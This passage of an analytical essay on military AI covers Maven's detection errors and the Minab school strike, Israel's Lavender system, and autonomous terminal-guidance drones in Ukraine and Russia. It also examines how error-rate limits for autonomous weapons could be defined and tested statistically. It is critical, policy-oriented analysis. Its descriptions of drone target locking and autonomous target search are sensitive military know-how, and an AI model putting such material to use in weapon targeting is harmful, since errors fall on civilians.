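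When special forces first tried Maven's software in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus. In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for the corps's human analysts. It did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data, an example of distribution shift. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre in Ukraine long after its deployment there.

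These figures are old, and the models have probably improved. More recent evidence may exist, but the Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* is classified, including its single recommendation.

Maven could still meet the lower threshold despite the 60% figure, because a program that is worse than an analyst can help by searching pictures that no analyst has time to open. Manson describes a case in which American forces were about to strike and the software quickly spotted a farmer crossing the field. The people watching took about 40 seconds to notice him, and they called off the strike. False alarms mostly waste time as long as somebody checks them properly, so the tool's value depends on that checking.

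### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). After 38 days they had struck more than 13,000, according to a White House count reported in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

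Several sources credit AI with this pace, but they differ on how many targets it proposed. A Washington Post story, reprinted as The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), reported that the military had used its most advanced AI yet to strike 1,000 targets. The Post's unnamed sources said that Maven had suggested "hundreds". By August, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) were writing in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Centcom had used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude itself suggested them. Some reports seem to have given the number of targets that American forces struck as the number that AI proposed.

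The difference matters because many of those targets were probably on file already. Albergotti reported that the United States has compiled target lists for decades, and that AI helps mainly with unknown or moving targets. For a known naval base, Maven may have only retrieved the entry, ranked it and matched it with a missile.

It is also hard to tell how much Maven sped up the campaign. CSIS describes a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which is a much smaller gain. The number of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, claimed that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", but the count of targets is evidence only of speed, not of better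 decisions.

### The school in Minab

On that first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what outsiders know comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

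The mistake began years before anyone used Maven for the strike. The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the military's main target database. The Decoder describes that database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entries. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, July 2026) relayed a CNN report that senior officers had also ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence.

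Early accounts blamed people. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that Centcom officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, and its sources thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. A week later, Albergotti's sources agreed, and he argued that AI might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search would have found the school.

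Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave the Los Angeles Times a more complicated account in September. The site was still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility when someone entered it into Maven, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had once taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven did much of that work in minutes. The officials said some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but could not explain why the personnel expected this. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike the company added a function to look for such deficiencies.

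Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, reducing Centcom's from ten people to one, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. It is also unclear whether Centcom carried out an optional procedure for verifying the intelligence behind a target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

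On this evidence, AI played a part in the strike, but the mistake of listing a school as a base was already in the database. Maven passed it on quickly, and people trusted the result because they thought the software had checked something it hadn't. The officials' account doesn't establish whether a trained model or ordinary database software put the site on the first day's list. The heise online article *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target.

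The same disaster could have happened without AI. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after people misidentified the target, and Maven had no part in it. But Defense One concludes from Minab that a model's reliability is too narrow a test when the military can select targets faster than it can validate them, a point that bears on Anthropic's argument. Even a perfect image classifier would not have helped if nobody had given it a recent image.

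The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran judged the strike by what people did. In September it concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding.

### Lavender

Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza raises a similar problem, except that the targets were people. In April 2024, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the army relied on Lavender to mark alleged militants. They said its list reached 37,000 people and had an error rate of about 10%. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The officers also said that a review could last 20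 seconds before an officer approved an attack.

The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but called the reported figures "baseless in fact". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". The military's account of the system's purpose and the officers' allegation about how people used it could both be true, because an officer can treat a database's output as a finished judgement even if its designers meant it as a starting point.

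Specialists have argued about Lavender's numbers since then, and in 2026 The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, still described them as disputed. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Peter Layton, who argued that such systems give more weight to whatever they can quantify, steer officers towards easier targets and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants.

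The Cove concludes that its argument about procedure holds even if the true figures were ten times better than reported. That's right about the need for a procedure, but the figures still matter, because a reviewer with 200 seconds might open the file and find that two men share a name, while one with 20 seconds can do little more than read the recommendation.

### Approval and influence

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI, with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, according to the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, told the commission, "The approval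 button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and that AI in Ukraine had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes.

Mysyshyn's point separates formal approval from actual influence, which official statements tend to treat as the same thing. Formal approval means that somebody with authority approved the attack, while actual influence is how far the recommendation determined that decision. One way to gauge influence is to ask whether the officer would have noticed and refused if the software had proposed the wrong building. If so, the officer's judgement mattered. Otherwise, the software in effect chose the target.

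A little arithmetic shows how approval can lose its value while the software stays the same. Let *N* be the number of targets the software proposes, *e* the share of them that are wrong, and *c* the share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch. The number of wrong attacks is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

In an invented example, a staff reviews 100 proposals a day, of which 5% are wrong. Careful checking catches 80% of the errors, leaving one wrong attack a day. The staff then starts handling 1,000 proposals a day. The software's error rate is unchanged, but the hurried reviewers catch only 20% of its mistakes, so there are 40 wrong attacks a day. The force also hits ten times as many genuine targets, so the system looks like a great success by the usual measures. If the reviewers caught nothing, there would be 50 wrong attacks a day, the same number as if the software had attacked on its own.

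Approval records can't reveal *c*. One officer told Manson how he quickly agreed with Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have been looking at 20 obvious tanks, in which case he was right to be quick. To find out whether he would catch mistakes, someone would have to add known ones to the queue and count how many he rejected. Even then, reviewers can judge only from the information they receive. Tom's Hardware reported a plan for Maven to begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. If a commander checks a proposed target against a report from the same system, that report isn't independent evidence.

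This makes it harder to say where the band ends. One option is to set the limit by who releases the weapon. That is easy to verify, because a log can record who gave the order, and it fits the Pentagon's categories. But under this test, Maven and Lavender count as aids to human decisions no matter how little their users check the output. The Minab strike also falls on the permitted side of the line that Anthropic and OpenAI drew, because people chose the school as a target and ordered the attack. A force could let software choose every target without crossing the upper threshold, as long as a person approved each one.

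The other option is to classify a system by whose judgement determines the target. This covers cases where a person approves a target without judging it, but taken literally it covers too much. Commanders have always relied on other people's judgements. The officers who approved the Minab strike depended on a database that people had filled in, and nobody would call the database an autonomous weapon. Influence is also a matter of degree, and it can change from one shift to the next as the queue of targets gets longer. General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in Ukraine, agreed that it was a weapons system. If he is right because Maven influences who gets attacked, a good map might also count as a weapons system.

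A workable definition can keep the formal test but set a stricter standard for approval. The Cove suggests that a military lawyer should ask before a strike whether the target is lawful on evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". In Minab, the independent evidence was a satellite photograph that showed a football pitch. If such evidence shows the target is lawful, and the officer has time to refuse, the software is advising and only has to meet the lower threshold. If nobody has such evidence, the approval adds no check on the target, and the software should be good enough to attack without approval. Under this definition, the same version of Maven could be within the band on a quiet day but below the standard for its actual use on the first day of a war.

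## AI that completes an attack after losing its operator

Jammers all along the front in Ukraine break the radio links between drones and their pilots, and both armies now fit some drones with software that finishes an attack without the pilot. A pilot who has lost the link cannot call off the strike, whereas someone who approves a target in Maven often still can a minute later.

### How terminal guidance works

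Terminal guidance steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. Small attack drones need it because jammers drown out the pilot's commands and the drone's video, and because hills or the curve of the Earth can block the signal at long range. Without it, a drone tends to crash or miss when it loses the signal.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such module, Underdog, made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot flies the drone by hand until the target is in view, places a square cursor over it and selects "pixel lock". The module then takes over. The simplest software of this kind stores the image patch under the cursor, looks for the closest match in each new frame, and steers to keep that match in the centre. It can do this without distinguishing a tank from a tractor. If the link fails after the lock, the drone continues towards whatever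 the pilot marked.

In a demonstration for the newspaper, a driver tried for half an hour to shake off a drone that had locked onto the vehicle, and failed. The test was easy for the drone because it took place in daylight, at low speeds, with a single vehicle among open fields. The test pilot also took back control just before impact, which a pilot whose signal was jammed could not have done.

Early versions of pixel lock worked from 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range had reached 2,000 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in 72, which is enough time for a family to come out of a house next to the target.

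### One change at a time

Suppose a pilot marks a particular tank at the edge of a village, and the link dies a second later. The drone keeps the tank in view and hits it. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon because an operator selected the individual target, even though nobody could intervene after the link died. If the definition required that someone be able to stop the weapon until impact, the drone would count as autonomous, but so would the HARM and most other homing missiles.

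Suppose the tank drives behind a barn. The drone loses sight of it, circles, and detects a tank coming out on the other side. A stored patch of pixels is a poor guide, because the tank has turned and the light has changed. The drone needs a trained classifier to recognise tanks, and a way to tell whether this is the same one. If it is, the drone is still semi-autonomous. If a second tank was already parked behind the barn, the drone may attack something that nobody selected. Its designers would call that a mistake rather than a selection, but the second tank's crew would still be killed. In this case, the Pentagon's category assumes that the software can tell one tank from another.

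In the next version, the marked tank has left and the drone attacks another of the same model. By the Pentagon's definition, the drone is now an autonomous weapon system, unless the operator had selected a specific formation that includes both tanks. The human is now "out of the loop". The drone also fits the Red Cross's description of an autonomous weapon, since it relies on a general target profile. Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign draws his moral line at about this point too, telling The New York Times that nobody should give drones the capacity to select targets autonomously.

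Finally, suppose the pilot marks no target. The drone flies to an area and attacks the first object that matches any type on a list, as the Israeli Harpy does with radars. It is autonomous under all these definitions. The length of the list and the size of the area greatly affect how dangerous the drone is, but they don't change how it is classified.

A drone might complete an attack on its own only when its link fails. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that weapons with autonomy as a fail-safe will often not be properly autonomous, because people control them until communications break down. That is right if the fail-safe only follows a target that was already marked. If the drone can pick a new target, it is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that "can" select and engage targets, even one that rarely does.

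Ukraine's limit is unclear. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found in 2025 that the country had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) states that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, which, taken literally, would outlaw Underdog, a product the government helped to fund. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, which is easier to reconcile with what Ukraine buys.

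### Drones that follow a marked target

Drones in Ukraine almost certainly complete attacks regularly on targets a pilot has marked. A New York Times reporter who visited manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units over 18 months described a strike on warehouses in the border village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. For the third attempt, the pilot used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The pilot and his navigator agreed on the building and released the drone, which lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall. A second drone filmed the impact, but nobody could tell whether the strike had hurt any soldiers.

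NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

It is less clear whether the Bumblebee only follows marked targets. Transformer reported that a human selects the target and the drone does the rest. But according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of Ukraine's Khartia brigade said in March 2026 that the drone's AI helps to pick a particular target from a database, and that it can work with or without a pilot. They may have meant that the software offers targets to the pilot, or that it can choose targets itself.

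The evidence for how often these drones hit their targets is much weaker than the evidence that they are used. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most units flying piloted attack drones hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%, mainly because of jamming. The Christian Science Monitor, which relayed the figures, added that the official expected AI to raise the hit rate to about 80%. In 2025, CSIS reported that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that destroying a target took one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

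Those numbers roughly agree, since a 12% hit rate means about eight drones per hit, but they come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, not from a controlled comparison. CSIS also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which fits only the top of its starting range. From 10%, it would be seven- or eightfold. The paper adds that precision was not very high and that Ukrainian forces expected a strike only within a "reasonable radius". Dir.bg's *Военните AI дронове на Ерик Шмид постигат 70% успеваемост в Украйна* reports over 70% direct hits for the Bumblebee but does not identify who counted them.

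Technicians who work with these weapons told The New York Times that they tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both this and the reported hit rates can be true if the AI hits more often than an average pilot with a jammed link but less often than a good pilot with a clear one. The evidence is good enough to conclude that terminal guidance helps a lot under jamming, but probably not to tell whether the gain is threefold or eightfold.

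### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

A report that surfaced in June 2026 describes a test from around mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Chasiv Yar with their links cut and a "Terminator mode" switched on. The drones used onboard AI to search for targets and attacked whatever they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Piloted drones later inspected the area, and the claimed result was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

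This is weak evidence. It depends on one named drone maker, who was speaking at a press event where officials said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. There was no video from the ten drones, so someone had to infer from later flights that they had caused the deaths, and soldiers on that front die from many other weapons.

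Even if the account is accurate, the result was poor for a weapon said to kill everything it sees. The ten drones are known to have hit three targets, a 30% success rate if each target took one drone. Piloted units did at least as well under jamming that summer. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop, but a single test with so few drones can hardly prove that either.

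### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that operators had sent the drone to that station and that it then chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself. His sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage.

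The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, with unencrypted pictures of the terrain and code that they said showed which objects the drone had been trained to attack.

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna does not prove the drone chose its target, because the drone could have been flying a preset route. The code is better evidence, but outsiders have only the Ukrainian account of it. Kramer's colleagues photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

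Other findings make the Ukrainian account more believable. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* described a different Russian drone, the V2U, which lacked the parts for operator control and appeared to select targets on its own, though that assessment also drew on Ukrainian analysis of captured drones. It is fairly well established that Russia is testing drones that can recognise and attack objects without an operator. One of them likely killed these three people, but this has not been independently confirmed.

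Reports called the drone fully autonomous but didn't make clear how its target was selected. If the operators selected the station and the software only chose where on it to hit, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. If it would have attacked any propane tank it came across, it was an autonomous weapon system. In either case, it isn't quite the same as the jammed drone in the thought experiment, because it apparently never had a link to its operators.

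The case is also weak evidence that machines choose targets badly. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reported that the drone failed to get round a building near the station. On this account, people had picked the civilian site, and three people died because the drone failed to navigate to it. A more capable drone would have hit the propane and might have killed more people.

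### The argument from necessity

Those who defend this kind of autonomy often argue that armies have to accept autonomous weapons. They say that enemies will jam the links between pilots and drones, so drones that need a link will fail, and that an army that forgoes autonomous weapons will face an opponent that has them. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told Schneider that autonomy over the last kilometre is "an absolute necessity" for forces under heavy jamming. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told The New York Times in 2025 that Ukraine had to field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat.

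The claim that AI helps drones hit targets despite jamming is well supported. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot says he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance. But jamming doesn't affect drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, because they don't need radio.

Drones that need a link to their operator fail more often than those that can complete an attack without one. This is a serious drawback when each miss uses up a drone and warns the enemy, but it's an exaggeration to say that linked drones will fail. The New York Times found at the end of 2025 that drones under full human control were far more abundant than semi-autonomous ones and caused most of the wounds on the battlefield.

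Russia and Ukraine are both already running tests. Ukraine has been trying out AI in Crimea that selects its own targets, according to Meduza. The communications director of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules and profits from the development, told LB.ua that nobody could stop it any more. Transformer compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had armed. The comparison assumes that the weapons bring an advantage, as terminal guidance apparently does. For drones that search on their own, the public evidence is one unconfirmed test with a mediocre result and a crash into a wall.

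The argument that drones need autonomy because links fail leaves unclear how much autonomy they need. If a link fails in the last kilometre, the drone needs only to follow the target that the pilot marked, and perhaps to find it again if it disappears behind a barn. Choosing a different target might be useful, but the broken link doesn't make it necessary. The case for letting a drone search for targets is stronger where jamming reaches so far out that the pilot never sees the target. Even there, a drone could fly to the known position of a bridge or a fuel depot and recognise it, so only moving targets beyond the pilot's view require a weapon that searches on its own.

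Another reason to go further is that drone pilots have become prime targets and Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reports his view that machines should do the fighting whenever possible. These pressures would favour drones without pilots even if jamming never broke a link. Needing such weapons can persuade a force to accept more risk, which lowers the capability band's upper threshold *U*, but it does not change their performance *q*. Nor does need suspend the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, because states already took military necessity into account when they wrote the law of armed conflict.

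### What happens when nobody can correct an error

Losing the link also removes the last chance to stop a mistake. The American forces who called off a strike because Maven had spotted a farmer could not have stopped a drone that had locked onto its target and lost its link. A pilot is legally required to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but a pilot whose link is jammed can't see that the situation has changed or stop the drone.

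A drone that has lost its operator can't be recalled, but neither can an artillery shell. Kramer mentions experts who want to require AI in future weapons because a drone with a camera can at least check what it is about to hit. The comparison with artillery works as a defence of a drone that follows the target its operator chose, since it is no more blind than a shell and usually more accurate. It works less well for a drone that picks a new target. A gunner has chosen where every shell should land, but nobody has judged whether the crew of a tank the drone found for itself is surrendering, or whether children are standing beside it.

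Losing the link can also make mistakes harder to investigate. Small Wars Journal warns that attacks completed without an operator may leave investigators without the operator logs or video they need to establish what happened. If its own link survives, a second drone can film the strike, as one did at Borysivka.

Fibre-optic cable avoids much of this by keeping the pilot in control under radio jamming. But the drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, and Horowitz asks what happens if somebody cuts it. The designer must still decide what the drone should do when it loses its pilot, though this happens less often.

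Aborting is the cautious choice when a drone loses its operator. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can return home, or fly on through the jamming until it recovers its satellite navigation. Designers could apply the same rule to a lost control link. But a cheap attack drone may lack the battery to get back, and landing with a live warhead would endanger the soldiers nearby. If every drone aborted on losing its link, the enemy could also defend a position by switching on a jammer. A general rule to abort would therefore defeat most of the purpose of terminal guidance. Aborting makes more sense in a village, where hitting the wrong target could do great harm, or when the drone has lost both its link and its target.

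A narrow target list helps only if people choose the right targets. If the classifier works, a list limited to one model of tank keeps a drone from attacking tractors, but not from attacking a tank crew climbing out with their hands up. Kokhanovskyy's drones, by his account, would attack anything they saw. The drone in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had a fairly specific list, but it included propane tanks.

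A force could combine these measures by letting a drone follow a marked target without a link, forbidding it to choose another, and making it abort if it loses sight of the target for more than a few seconds. The time limit is difficult to set because a longer one gives the drone more chances both to find the marked tank again and to mistake a different vehicle for it. The hit rates from Ukraine don't measure how often such mistakes happen, since destroying the wrong tank may still count as a hit.

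## Defining the limit by measured reliability

Amodei argued that AI must stay out of fully autonomous weapons because it is unreliable. It therefore seems natural to define the upper threshold as a maximum error rate, below which a force could let an AI attack without approval of each target. Amodei proposed no such rate, and there was no customary one for him to use. *Before applying AI to war, we'd better think about its limitations* (The Strategist, 2024) reports that the accuracy experts expect differs from system to system, and asks whether 95% would be good enough for life-or-death decisions. Nobody can answer that question as it stands, because "95% accurate" leaves out most of what a commander would need to know.

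### What the number has to specify

A usable limit might require tests to show, with 95% confidence, that in open desert by day the weapon attacks fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the civilian vehicles it encounters. This specifies the error, its maximum rate, the conditions under which that rate holds, and how sure the testers must be.

The rate needs a clear denominator. The same weapon could attack 1 in 10,000 of the civilian vehicles it meets, get one attack in 20 wrong, and hit a civilian vehicle once every 500 hours of flight. A manufacturer would probably advertise the first figure, while people who live under the flight path might care more about the last.

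The error needs a definition too, because a weapon can attack something it should have spared or miss something it was sent to destroy. The law of armed conflict protects civilians from the first mistake, but no rule obliges an army to hit every military target. Missed targets can still lead to deaths, as when a ship's gun fails to fire at an incoming missile. A single accuracy figure combines the two kinds of mistake. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4, by now an old model, judged whether 100 plans for a block-stacking puzzle would work. Its overall accuracy was 61%, but it rejected only 1 of the 55 valid plans while accepting 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

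Engineers can adjust the score a classifier must reach before it labels a vehicle a tank. If they raise this cut-off, the classifier mistakes fewer buses for tanks but misses more tanks. Testing cannot determine how many missed tanks are acceptable to spare one bus, so somebody has to decide that before testing starts.

Even a weapon that could perfectly tell tanks from buses could make unlawful attacks, because recognising a tank doesn't settle whether it is lawful to attack it. A classifier's error rate in labelling vehicles is therefore usually lower than the rate of unlawful attacks by a weapon that relies on it.

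### Why the same classifier can be right 16% or 99.9% of the time

Suppose a classifier detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. A drone carries it over a busy region with 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. It flags 19 of the military vehicles and about 100 of the 9,980 civilian ones, so only 19 of its roughly 119 flags, or 16%, are correct.

The same drone then flies over a column of 20 vehicles, 18 of them military. It flags about 17 of the 18, and there are only two civilian vehicles it could flag by mistake. Over 99% of its flags are right.

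| | Busy region | Military column |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 10,000 | 20 |
| Military vehicles | 20 | 18 |
| Correct flags (average) | 19 | 17.1 |
| Wrong flags (average) | 99.8 | 0.02 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 99.9% |
| Share of all vehicles labelled correctly | 99.0% | 95.4% |

The classifier has higher overall accuracy in the busy region, even though attacking everything it flagged there would be a massacre. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate in that region, so the threshold cannot be based on accuracy alone.

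In general, if a share *m* of the vehicles is military, the classifier detects a share *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the civilian ones, the share of its flags that are right is

*md* / (*md* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

The classifier's makers can improve *d* and *f*, but *m* depends on where the commander sends the weapon and who is on the road. To make 99% of the flags correct in the busy region without detecting fewer military vehicles, they would have to cut *f* from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 52,000.

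The share of correct flags may also not be the right thing to limit. A civilian driver has a 1% chance of being flagged in either place. A rule that sets a minimum share of correct attacks would let the drone attack the column but keep it away from the busy region. A rule that limits the risk to each civilian would treat the two places alike. A commander who wants to avoid a large number of deaths also needs a limit on the total.

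The classifier is still useful in the busy region if people check the vehicles it flags. They would check about 119 vehicles instead of 10,000 and find 19 of the 20 military ones. In that region, the classifier is well above the lower threshold of the capability band and far below any plausible upper threshold.

### What it costs to prove a low error rate

Suppose a force sets a limit of 1 wrong attack per 10,000 civilian vehicles. Making no mistakes in 100 trials is very weak evidence that a weapon meets this limit, since a weapon that fails 1% of the time would also make no mistakes in more than a third of such tests.

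The calculation is short. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, testers need that chance to be no more than 5%. For small values of *p*, this works out at

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Showing that it is below the 1 in 52,000 needed in the busy region takes about 156,000 trials without a failure, all with civilian vehicles.

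The rule assumes that the weapon is tested only once. A weapon that fails on average once in 10,000 encounters has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If its maker can make a trivial change and repeat the test, the weapon has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

A computer can easily process thirty thousand pictures, but collecting that many independent ones is harder. Thousands of frames showing one lorry from slightly different angles amount to little more than one trial. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used a European military collection with 10,683 labelled people and vehicles, but the images came from 80 videos, recorded at one site in France and one in Norway. If each video counts as one trial, a flawless result would show only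 that fewer than about 4% of such videos cause a mistake. For questions about climate or terrain, the number of independent trials is closer to two, because the videos cover only two sites.

Language models need even more trials, because the same input can produce different outputs. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes that a prompt that causes no failure in a few attempts may still cause one in later attempts. Testers would have to vary the situations and repeat each one.

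Proving that a system is unfit takes far fewer trials than proving that it is fit. Ten wrong attacks in the first hundred trials would show that it fails any limit discussed here. Measured reliability is therefore better for keeping an unfit system out of a weapon than for establishing that a system is ready.

### When the place of use differs from the place of testing

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble the battlefield. Accuracy can fall sharply when they don't, as a recent test on radar images of the ground shows. Armed forces use such images because radar works at night and through cloud. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart. It identified the right type in 96.8% of fresh images from the two scenes it had trained on, but in only 22.8% of images from three new scenes (a factory,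 an urban area and woodland). Guessing would have scored 2.5%.

Shaya then trained the network on pictures with the vehicles blanked out. In the familiar scenes it identified the missing vehicle correctly 75.6% of the time, evidently because particular vehicles tended to appear against particular ground. In the new scenes, where the background no longer helped, the score fell to 6.9%. A network given only the vehicles scored 30.8% in the new scenes, somewhat better than one given the whole picture, so the background had caused some of the errors. But removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost, so most of the failure had some other cause.

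The standard test for this kind of software, a set of radar pictures of ten military vehicles, has the same flaw. Networks score about 99% on it, but Shaya's network still scored 73.3% when it was given only a thin frame of background around the edge of each picture.

These results show that a score of 97% or 99% may depend heavily on the scenery, and that testers won't discover this if they take their test pictures from the same places as the training pictures. They don't show how often a weapon would attack a bus, because telling 40 types of civilian vehicle apart is harder than telling a bus from a tank, and an army would train on more than two scenes.

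More training data can fix a particular gap once somebody has noticed it. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the remedy for Maven in Ukraine was to add satellite images of the country to its training data. Testing can also create a gap. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a weapon might be trained on data from many climates but field-tested only in temperate Europe. If engineers keep adjusting it to do well in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics.

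*SULAND v2* (2026) tested software that looks for landmines in pictures from drones and ground robots. Every detector lost accuracy when conditions changed, but some lost far less than others.

Liezenga and colleagues tested civilian software in a military setting by running eight families of publicly available detectors, none trained on military pictures, on the French and Norwegian videos. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a car. The best scored 29.3% on average precision, which combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved results on aerial video, but every detector still did badly on small objects seen from above.

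A detection counts as correct in that score only if the program draws its box in nearly the right place, and some boxes failed because they left out the tank's gun barrel, so the score doesn't mean the software was wrong 71% of the time. The study is good evidence against putting a civilian detector straight into a weapon, but it shows little about detectors that manufacturers have trained on their own military data. Liezenga and colleagues say that what counts as "reasonable performance" in an operation is an open question and depends on the context.

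### Software that knows when to hold back

Distribution shift would matter much less if a weapon could detect unfamiliar conditions and refuse to attack. Some software does this fairly well. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a civilian classifier that abstains when its confidence is low. On 311 vehicles from a new set of roadside pictures, its trouble with minivans was mainly that it abstained more often, on 25% of them, up from 2.4%. It performed well on most other common types.

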